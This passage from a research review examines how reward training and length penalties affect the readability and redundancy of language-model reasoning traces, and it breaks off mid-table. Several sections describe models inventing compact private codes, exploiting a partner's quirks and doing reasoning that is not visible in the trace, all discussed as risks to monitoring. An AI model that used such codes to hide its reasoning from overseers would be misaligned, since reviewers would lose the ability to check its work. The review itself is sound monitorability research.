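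The evidence for the hypothesis about new tasks is weaker still, because it rests on one model that could already do the task and two that mostly couldn't. All three are tiny by current standards, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The experiments still make it plausible that drift can begin without pressure to be brief.

### The pull of the starting model

Other research suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model no more than necessary. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reward depended only on success and included no term to keep the model close to its starting point. Even so, reinforcement learning damaged the models' other abilities much less than supervised training that reached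 the same performance on the new task. It also changed their outputs less, as measured by KL divergence from the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to write, while supervised training can pull the model towards text it would never have produced. They compared four methods on the science questions. Those that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

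They also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the model closest to the starting one among all those that are always right:

π† = arg min KL(π ‖ π₀)

Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are right and in ordinary English, 10% are right and in telegraphic English, and 60% are wrong. The closest model that is always right drops the wrong attempts and keeps the others in proportion, so it writes ordinary English 75% of the time. It is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits, from the starting model. A model that was always right but always telegraphic would be 3.3 bits away. On this account, the model keeps using ordinary English because it can always be right without abandoning it.

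The theorem also suggests that learning a hard task doesn't have to change the language much. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the closest model that always solves it is about 10 bits away. Spread over a trace of 500 tokens, that is 0.02 bits per token. But the calculation treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. The calculation also fails for questions that the model never solves.

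Shenfeld and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Sullivan and Koller, who found traces from reinforcement learning harder to follow than traces from supervised training. A model can stay close to its starting point without staying close to human language. Training on worked solutions can move a model far from its starting point and still make its traces easier to read.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can severely narrow a model's outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained eight toy models that predict each token only from the one before. Nearly all their outputs became valid, but the variety collapsed, and the models moved further from the distribution they were meant to match. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximising average reward causes such collapse.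 The toy models' collapse is compatible with the theorem if a model that simple can't produce outputs that are both varied and always valid, because even the closest perfect model is then far from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their finding holds for the largest models.

Developers often strengthen the pull of the starting model by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under this rule:

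π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

Two traces with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. If the starting model was three times as likely to produce the ordinary English version of a trace as a telegraphic version with the same reward, the final model would be too. An outcome reward therefore preserves human wording wherever that wording doesn't lower the reward.

A length penalty removes that protection because the two versions no longer receive the same reward. In the example with four attempts, a right answer in 900 tokens received 0.05 more than one in 1,000. Arora and Zanette set β to 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. At the optimum, with the mean and spread held fixed, a difference of 0.05 would multiply the odds in favour of the shorter trace by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. That would overwhelm any tendency to write ordinary English. Arora and Zanette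 stopped after 100 training steps, far short of that optimum.

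## Experiments with agents that invent their own language

Outcome rewards and length penalties act on models that already write English. In simpler experiments, neural networks start with no language and have to invent one. Researchers can then penalize length or add noise to the channel, one at a time, which nobody can do with a human language.

Most of these experiments use a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 papers, explains how the game shaped the field. One network, the speaker, sees an item and sends a series of symbols. Another, the listener, tries to identify the item from those symbols. Both earn a reward if the listener is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, but if the speaker happens to send "7 7 2" and the listener guesses correctly, training makes both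 more likely to do the same again.

### Long messages for common items

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) ran this game with 1,000 items in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*. Some items came up much more often than others, as words do in a language. The most common item appeared in 13% of rounds and the rarest in about 0.01%. A message could have up to 30 symbols, including one that marked its end.

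These networks gave the most common items the longest messages, whereas human languages give common words short forms. Nearly all the messages were close to the length limit. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message in use had 29.4 symbols, while the best possible code would have needed 2.3. With an alphabet of 1,000, one symbol and the end marker would have been enough for any item, yet messages still averaged almost 30 symbols.

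The long messages resulted from the listener's design. It was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed list of numbers. It identifies the item from the final summary, so it can distinguish two messages more easily if their summaries are very different. Chaabouni and colleagues gave various codes to untrained listeners and found that the long invented messages produced summaries further apart than those from efficient codes or real words. Untrained speakers showed no bias toward long messages, but training did not penalize length, so they learned to write whatever the listener could distinguish best. In an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues (2017), people also preferred longer, more distinctive words when these took no extra effort.

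When Chaabouni and colleagues penalized the speaker for each symbol, the average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.2 symbols, and common items got shorter messages. However, fewer pairs of agents learned to communicate, and none did under the heaviest penalties.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which symbols the listener used by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Without a length penalty, only 11% of symbols affected the answer, and these were at the very end of the message.

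They next made the speaker "lazy" and the listener "impatient". A lazy speaker pays for length, but hardly anything until communication works. The charge per symbol is

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

which is about 70 times as high at 99% accuracy as at 90%. An impatient listener guesses after every symbol, and its training score averages all these guesses, so messages do better if they give the information early.

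With both laziness and impatience, mean length fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, about the same as for common words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Laziness alone did not shorten the messages. The useful symbols came last, so shortening a message lowered accuracy, which switched off the length penalty. Impatience alone reduced the mean length to about 20 symbols. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a later review, found that similar changes removed most of the differences between invented codes and human languages, and used this case as its main illustration.

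An outcome reward resembles a patient listener, because nothing in it favours reaching a useful result early.

Even with a lazy speaker and an impatient listener, 40% of symbols seemed to make no difference to the answer when replaced. But this test can't distinguish a useless symbol from a backup, because if two symbols carry the same information, replacing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged.

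### Adding noise to the channel

Every symbol arrived intact in those games, so redundant symbols had no use. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) introduced a game in which symbols could be lost. The speaker described a photograph in ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the listener had to find it among 1,024 photographs. In the noisy version, the program hid each symbol from the listener with a probability of 50%. The speaker learned whether the guess was right, but not which symbols the listener had missed.

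| Training | Accuracy with all symbols visible | Accuracy with each symbol hidden half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 99% | 11% |
| With noise | 99% | 82% |

Picking one photograph out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 can carry up to 43 bits. Both pairs of networks therefore had spare capacity, but only the pair that trained with noise used it to protect the message. In a harder test with 4,096 photographs, the noise-trained pair did about as well with five symbols missing as the other pair did with one missing.

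This is strong evidence that noise can produce redundancy, because only the noise differed, not the networks or the task. It doesn't show how much redundancy would survive if the networks were penalized for each symbol, since every message had ten symbols. Training with hidden symbols also gave no advantage when the researchers disturbed the images instead of the messages.

Noise can also affect the structure of a code. In *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) found that a range of noise levels encouraged messages built from reusable parts.

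Other experiments teach networks a small artificial language and then observe which parts of it they drop. In *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (2023), pairs of networks learned languages with optional case markers and then earned rewards for communicating. Like human learners, they dropped the markers more often when a fixed word order made the markers redundant. *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021) reports that this pattern had not clearly appeared in earlier experiments, where networks only learned the language from one another. The need to communicate may therefore matter more than learning, although the experiments differed in other ways.

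### Agents that start with English

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots at Facebook on 5,808 human negotiations over how to divide books, hats and balls. The bots then practised against each other for points. When training updated both bots, their wording diverged from human language.

Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a transcript in which one bot keeps repeating "to me" and the other answers with strings of "i" and full stops. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. The bots' language had become more repetitive, not more compressed, which makes sense because nothing penalized them for using more words. In The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, the researcher Dhruv Batra explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English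 language." That headline was misleading. According to The Independent, the researchers ended these chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people, not because the results frightened them.

Lewis and colleagues solved the problem by training only one bot against a fixed partner and adding one update on human dialogues after every four updates from rewards. The trained bot then predicted human messages only about 0.1 bits per token worse than before. But it also adapted to its partner's weaknesses. It beat the fixed bot 7.1 points to 4.2 and lost to people 4.3 to 5.0, partly because it kept rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the bot. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a fixed listener largely prevents word meanings from shifting but a speaker can still learn to exploit its quirks.

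Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several ways of keeping a speaker close to English. The speaker had to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. The researchers trained the speaker and listener together, then tested the speaker with people. Random guessing would score 50%.

| How the speaker learned | Success with its partner | Success with people |
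|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then rewards | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then rewards with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and rewards together | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, then rewards for choosing among its captions | 83% | 86% |

A speaker's success with its partner poorly predicted its success with people. The speaker trained on captions and then with rewards produced text such as "it is camping camping", and one of the other speakers used "tree" to mean the ground. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model, or continuing to train on captions partly restored people's understanding, but people still understood both speakers less well than one that had never received rewards. The last method in the table avoided this by freezing the caption model, which wrote 20 captions, and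 using rewards to train only the part that chose between them.

Even correct English did not guarantee that people would understand the speaker. In another test, the speaker had to choose from captions written by people. When rewards trained only its choice of caption, its partner picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When rewards also changed how both networks processed images, the partner's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one. The two networks had evidently attached an extra meaning to the sentence. The effect on people was small, but checking such a caption for grammar and accuracy would have revealed nothing wrong.

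### From two small networks to one large model

Peters and colleagues note that research on emergent language has not examined communication with oneself, which is the closest match to a reasoning trace. The same weights write and read a trace, so the model as a reader is more like a jointly trained partner than a fixed listener, and it provides no fixed standard of English.

The speaker in a signalling game knows the item from the start and only has to communicate it, but a reasoning model usually has to work out the answer as it writes its trace. A penalty that harmlessly removes unused symbols from a signal could therefore remove necessary steps from a trace.

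The preference for long messages may not carry over to transformers, because it came from a listener that compressed each message into one summary. A transformer can attend to each earlier token directly, and Chaabouni and colleagues did not test one. Longer traces can still help a transformer, but by giving it more computation.

The largest difference between these agents and modern models is pretraining. The signalling networks started with no language, and the negotiation bots learned theirs from fewer than 6,000 conversations. Modern models are pretrained on far more English, so rewards have to overcome a much stronger tendency to write it.

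### Large models under a tight budget

People who repeatedly describe the same picture to each other soon shorten their descriptions, but language models usually don't. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of GPT-5 models identified pictures successfully but remained wordy.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to describe photographs that recurred during a game. When training favoured only successful descriptions, the descriptions grew 7% longer over the game. When it favoured only short ones, listeners made more mistakes. When it favoured the shortest description that worked, length fell by 41% over the game, and people understood the later descriptions better than the first ones. The listener model stayed fixed during training, which probably helped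 keep the short descriptions readable.

Some models can also invent a code without any change to their weights. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, had pairs of models treat a fictional cube-shaped alien. One model could see the symptoms and act on the alien, and the other had the list of remedies. With a limit of 2,000 characters per round, the models wrote English and succeeded 92% of the time. When the limit was 150 characters, one instruction in full English could use it up, and one pair of GPT-5.4 models wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle tone at all six faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left.

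Such codes emerged when the models could also talk without a limit between rounds. Without these discussions the models generally failed, and most runs failed even with them. Two weaker open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, never developed a code. The codes differed from run to run, as the wording of traces did in Sullivan and Koller's experiments.

These results weaken the argument that a private code is hard to develop because writing and reading have to change together. Capable models can agree on a code in plain language and start using it at once. A reasoning model could likewise define an abbreviation early in its trace, but an overseer who read the definition could then decode it. The budget also counted characters, which encourages abbreviation more than a penalty on tokens would. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) tests something closer to a token penalty. Its models devise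 symbol systems for reasoning, and the method selects those that give correct answers in few tokens. The models can switch between compact and more redundant systems. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models also produced more efficient variants of language, but they were explicitly asked to.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and even Llama partly learned codes that it had failed to invent. Some codes were much easier to learn than others, but resembling English didn't seem to help. Success rose from 85% with the original pair to 97% with the new pair for one GPT-5.4 code, but fell from 94% to 55% for one Opus 4.7 code. An outside monitor would face much the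 same task as the newcomers, except that the newcomers could ask their partners what a symbol meant.

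## Tests that add, remove or rewrite tokens in a trace

Researchers can test what purpose redundancy serves in a reasoning model's English trace by editing the trace and checking whether the answer gets worse. Most of these tests leave the model's weights unchanged.

A model can do worse on an edited trace because the text is unlike anything it would normally write or read (off-distribution text). Wang and Reid checked how unnatural rewritten traces are by running 335 wordy rewrites through a procedure that rejects tokens the model would be unlikely to write. The procedure rejected the first token of every rewrite, even when the same model had produced the rewrite from a different prompt. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the removed text, while unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence that it didn't, because accuracy held despite the unusual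 text.

### Adding tokens that mean nothing

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced traces with rows of dots to test whether some of a trace's benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the words. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with the dots than when they answered at once.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers could learn to use filler tokens. They trained small models on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. On some of these problems, models that wrote dots matched models that wrote out their reasoning. This worked only when the problem split into parts that a model could work on in parallel and the training included written reasoning that split in the same way. Goyal and colleagues (2024)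 found that special "pause" tokens helped models pretrained with them, but gave mixed results when the tokens were introduced only after pretraining.

Some newer models benefit from filler without any such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45%. This rose to 51% with either a count from 1 to 300 before the answer or five copies of the problem, and dots or mock Latin worked about as well as counting. The model solved 91% when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens, so filler gave only a small part of a trace's benefit.

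Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than filler, especially for weaker models. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53% to 68% when each problem appeared ten times in the prompt, but fell to 32% with counting as filler. One possible reason is that a transformer processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it has the whole problem in context while processing the later copies but not while processing the first.

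Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models by inserting the numbers 1 to 100 before the answer. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46%, 57% | 72%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35%, 33% | 71%, 78% |
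| GLM-5 | 12%, 13% | 42%, 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11%, 10% | 70%, 69% |

The kind of filler mattered too. In multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped it most when there were five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B got about 91% of multiplications right without filler but almost none after lists of animals or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. The drop is therefore weak evidence that this off-distribution text impaired its ability to multiply.

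*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside a model while it processes filler dots. The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the researchers could read the first number from the model's internal activity at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. They also copied the stored activity at the dots from one equation problem to another. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the new answer was correct for the problem the activity came from. The model evidently uses the positions of the meaningless dots for part of the calculation.

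With filler, the intermediate values formed in the same order as without it, from lower to higher layers, but were spread over more positions. In a written trace, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. These results support the earlier argument that an uninformative token makes a computation wider but not much deeper. But extra computation can't explain every gain. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from taking in any information about the question, and it still helped.

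Baherwani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test whether Qwen3-235B would learn to use filler better. On multiplication, the model settled on lists of colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet within about 30 training steps, but these gave it no lasting advantage. So training can make a model strongly prefer particular words that barely improve its answers.

Redundant English might help a little for the same reason that meaningless tokens can. But in these tests the model would otherwise have written nothing before its answer, whereas a trace already gives it many tokens to compute with. To test filler within a trace, Wang and Reid padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. Real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded solutions.

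### Comparing natural traces that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid's main experiment avoids off-distribution text by using only traces that the models wrote themselves. They gave 25 models the same questions many times and looked for pairs of traces in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model, shown the traces with their numbers hidden, checked that both followed the same plan. This check matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, which makes length look harmful. For one Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all traces but close to zero among traces with the same plan.

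On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer traces of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 0. For five models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, the longer traces were 1.9 points more accurate. Models that other groups trained in much the same way showed no such benefit, so it seems specific to DeepSeek's versions.

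The researchers also classified what the longer traces added. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. Checks, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, were more common when only the longer trace was right. This is good evidence that much of the extra wording in ordinary traces neither helps nor hurts. If so, an outcome reward would have little systematic effect on it. However, even the shorter traces were in the model's usual style, so the experiment doesn't show how well telegraphic English would work.

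In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote solutions in concise and wordy versions with the same steps. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. When the researchers hid every number, this advantage grew to a median of 3.2 times its original size. On one set of school problems, Qwen3-4B's gain rose from 0.5 points to 22.6. Redundant wording helped most when information was missing, but numbers don't normally disappear from a model's own trace, so the model would seldom need this protection.

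### Deleting steps and words

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, tested whether models can do without the predictable steps in a trace. They scored each step by its average entropy, which measures how unsure the model was about each token as it wrote:

step entropy = (1 / *M*) Σ *H*ₜ

*M* is the number of tokens in the step and *H*ₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at token *t*. The researchers replaced the lowest-scoring steps with a marker meaning "skip" and had the model answer from what remained.

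On 50 mathematics problems, deleting the most predictable (lowest-entropy) steps first did not reduce the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 until more than 80% of the steps were gone. These steps were short and contained about 40% of the tokens. Deleting steps at random reduced accuracy starting at 40% of steps, and deleting the highest-entropy steps first reduced it immediately. On harder problems, fewer steps could be deleted before accuracy fell. On AIME 2024, removing the most predictable 80% of steps lowered this model's accuracy from 63% to 57%, a difference of only two questions. Across 40,000 problems, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2%.

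Li and colleagues support their method with a proof about mutual information:

I(step ; answer | other steps) ≤ H(step | earlier steps)

A predictable step can add little information about the answer beyond what the other steps provide, but the model may still need to write it down, as with the intermediate result 17 × 20 = 340 when calculating 17 × 24.

Another limitation is that the researchers deleted steps only after the model had written the complete trace, so the remaining steps could contain results it had worked out in the deleted ones. The experiment shows that a model can answer from a fifth of its steps, but not that it could have written those steps without first writing the others.

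Deleting individual tokens did much more damage. In a larger version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell sharply after Li and colleagues removed the most predictable 20% of tokens. They attribute the drop to broken sentences that the model could no longer follow. Alternatively, some predictable tokens, such as intermediate results, may be essential.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, chose tokens differently. At each stage, they deleted the token whose removal did least to lower

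log P(remaining trace, answer | question)

as estimated by a language model, and then recalculated the effect of deleting each remaining token. In 1,000 solutions to school arithmetic problems, pronouns and other referring expressions went early and mathematical symbols stayed longest. Arithmetic written in words went sooner than arithmetic in symbols. Grammatical words disappeared at close to the average rate, which may seem surprising if they are dispensable. However, this method favours remaining text that looks probable, so it may keep grammatical words because they are usual in English and not because the answer depends on them.

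They then trained weaker models on the shortened solutions. These models did better than others trained on equally short solutions with the most predictable tokens removed, so a token's predictability is a poor guide to whether a model can do without it. Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation for why deleting by predictability worked badly, because training gave the models a chance to get used to it.

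Deleting a passage can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't need the reasoning in it. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write about one question before answering another, and penalized it for working on the second question too early. It answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the passage about the first question lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing the passage with a single random token restored the original accuracy, so the model only needed something in that position.

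### Asking for shorter reasoning

A researcher can instead ask the model to be brief. The model then has to produce each step from the shortened text, so it can't benefit from reasoning that somebody later deletes. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 instructions on models without the long reasoning training used for models like R1. The table gives accuracy and average token count on one set of mathematics questions.

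| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |

GPT-4o used 68% fewer tokens when it wrote without proper grammar, and its accuracy fell by two percentage points. Dropping grammar alone would hardly save that many tokens, so the model probably left out steps or explanations too. Llama lost more accuracy, so a weaker model may depend more on ordinary wording or on the missing steps.

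Results for nearly all the instructions lay close to a single curve relating length to accuracy, whether the model wrote bullet points, equations or Chinese. Lee and colleagues explain this with the idea of token complexity, the minimum number of tokens that a model needs for a particular question. If *t* is the length of the response and τ is this minimum, the hypothesis is that

the answer is right if and only if *t* ≥ τ

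For one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's minimum for a correct answer was about 53 tokens. With 29 of the 31 instructions, it was right when it wrote more than that and wrong when it wrote less. Across all the models and questions, the best length threshold for each question correctly classified about 90–97% of answers as right or wrong.

These figures make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, and a question that a model always or never answers correctly fits the rule perfectly. The rule also can't hold for every kind of text, since a trace of 53 blank spaces wouldn't solve the problem. Still, it gives a useful estimate of how many unnecessary tokens models write. Using only the minimum for each question on MATH-500, GPT-4o would have averaged 172 tokens instead of 635.

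Lee and colleagues conclude that length matters most, while Wang and Reid find that it hardly matters once the plan is fixed. These findings can both be right if extra length helps only until the necessary steps fit. Lee and colleagues' instructions often made responses too short to contain those steps, whereas even the shorter traces in Wang and Reid's pairs were usually long enough.

Capable models can also read text far denser than a person would write. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents without keeping them readable for people. The compressed versions mixed abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. They were 27.9% of the original length and kept 99.5% of the meaning by the researchers' measure. Average surprisal, calculated from DeepSeek V4 Pro's predictions, rose from about 2.9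 bits per token to 6.8, so much of the formal redundancy had gone. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. This comparison used only ten documents with three questions each.

Models could often read one another's compressed text, so it was not a private code. In a larger test, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of questions correctly from the original documents, 90% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions, 79% from its own and 70% from Kimi's. Some models compressed much more heavily than others, which probably explains part of the difference.

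Reading a dense document is easier than reasoning in dense language, since all the content exists before the compression begins. Heavier compression often led the reading model to write a longer trace of its own, which offset some of the token savings. Still, the experiment suggests that models can use much denser text than they normally write without first learning a new code. Overseers who couldn't read such text themselves could have another model read it.

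### Damaging a trace

Researchers can also add transmission noise, which traces normally lack. Von Recum and colleagues tested the wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text described earlier, and also inserted random characters into a step until those characters made up a third of it. They tried each kind of damage at five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times from each point.

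The models usually recovered, larger ones more often than smaller ones, and early damage did more harm than late damage. Recovering from errors and irrelevant text sometimes made traces more than 200% longer. This suggests that, instead of restoring the damaged step from its context as a listener restores a missing *s*, models often work the problem out again.

The test may make recovery look easier than it is in practice. All nine models had already solved every problem, and only one step was damaged at a time. The random characters are also unlike models' own mistakes, which tend to look plausible. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) uses a more varied set of errors, including wrong arithmetic, wrong unit conversions, missing steps and superfluous steps. Testing missing and superfluous steps separately can help show how much harm comes from losing useful redundancy and how much comes from having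 too much redundancy.

### How evenly traces spread information

Researchers can also study redundancy without changing a trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) uses a file-compression program as a rough measure, which gives one figure for a whole trace but doesn't show where the redundancy is. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) calculated the average entropy of each step to test whether good reasoning spreads information evenly, as speakers are thought to do.

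The researchers measured evenness in two ways. Global evenness is low if the entropy of the steps varies widely over the whole trace. Local evenness is low if there are many unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps. They sampled five traces per question and used each measure to choose one. On AIME 2025, a small model trained on R1's traces averaged 40%. Choosing the globally least even trace gave 52%, against 33% for the most even. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave 53%, against 27% for the one with the most.

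The two findings are compatible, because a trace's entropy can change a lot without changing suddenly. Suppose the entropy of six steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This trace is globally uneven, with a variance of 0.12, but has no sudden jump. A trace with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 has a similar variance, 0.14, but jumps up and straight back down. Correct traces tended to look more like the first. Their entropy fluctuated early and then fell almost to zero, while incorrect traces stayed noisy.

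A shorter version of the study, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), reports the same result for global unevenness but mixed effects for local evenness. It tested only Qwen3-8B and suggests that successful reasoning involves abrupt insights, which fits poorly with the smooth transitions in the longer version. The longer version covers three models and more kinds of question, so its result deserves more weight, but there are exceptions. On another mathematics competition, one model scored 27% with the globally most even traces and 18% with the least even.

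The contrast with human speech is also uncertain. Uniform information density mainly concerns words and sentences, whereas Gwak and colleagues averaged over whole steps. They also did not apply their measures to human solutions, which might likewise begin with uncertainty and end with routine calculation. The results also do not show that unevenness causes success. A model that has found the answer can predict most of what remains to be written, while one that is stuck stays uncertain. The highly redundant ending of a correct trace may therefore result from having solved the problem.

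## Training runs that push on length or readability

Editing a finished trace shows which parts the model can currently do without. Training changes what the model writes and may also change what it needs, so comparing traces from models trained under different rewards is a more direct test of whether optimization removes redundancy.

### Rewarding only right answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from early 2025, is the best-known model trained with a reward that depended almost entirely on the answer. Its traces became longer but harder to read during training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1-Zero and some related models often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their traces, then gave coherent final answers.

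The traces probably grew partly because longer reasoning worked better, but the way the program computes updates may also have contributed. The original version of DeepSeek's training method divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length. Each token of a right answer therefore gets twice as strong a push in a 500-token attempt as in an equally good 1,000-token one. Training also discourages each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer only half as much as each token of a 500-token one. This pushes a model towards shorter answers when it is mostly right and longer ones when it is mostly wrong. R1-Zero got most AIME problems wrong at first, so there were many wrong answers for this effect to lengthen.

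Arora and Zanette saw the same effect in a run where responses got shorter. With their length penalty set to zero, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1, and its responses on MATH-500 still shrank from 4,044 tokens to 3,340. They later traced this to the division by length in their training software. Without that division, the average reduction across three sets of problems almost vanished. A run that rewards only correctness can therefore contain a hidden pressure on length.

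DeepSeek tried to repair the language mixing when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It first taught the model from thousands of readable traces, then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the question's language, so a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.9 on an English question. In a separate test on a small model, that share declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Math accuracy was about the same either way, and programming accuracy was slightly lower with the reward.

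The small drop in accuracy may mean that mixing languages helped the model think, as is sometimes claimed, but a second reward can lower accuracy just by competing with the first. If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, for instance, their rewards differ only because of their language, so the whole update goes toward changing the language. Testing whether mixing languages helped would require a comparison with another harmless reward of equal weight. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero, so readable traces were at least compatible with high accuracy, although DeepSeek had changed much else in between.

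The reward is also a narrow measure of readability. Fluent but meaningless English receives the full reward, and so does a trace that uses "profit" to mean revenue.

Other runs suggest that the effect of an outcome reward depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* trained models on chess in different ways before applying reinforcement learning. Models first trained to name the best move directly became the strongest players, but their reasoning no longer matched the moves they chose. Those first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves. The models trained to name the best move directly could probably find a good move without a trace, which would make their reasoning vestigial.

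Some researchers had reported that traces become easier to monitor early in this kind of training, without anyone aiming for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested this across model families and task types and found that the improvement depended strongly on the training data. Varied data and instruction-following data were both important. An outcome reward alone doesn't guarantee an improvement or a decline.

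### What a length penalty removes first

Traces get shorter when training penalizes each additional token. The table gives the average response length and accuracy of Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model on three problem sets, ordered from easiest to hardest. A higher α means a stronger penalty.

| Training | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 tokens, 93% | 4,044 tokens, 93% | 13,173 tokens, 56% |
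| α = 0 | 1,346 tokens, 94% | 3,340 tokens, 93% | 11,725 tokens, 54% |
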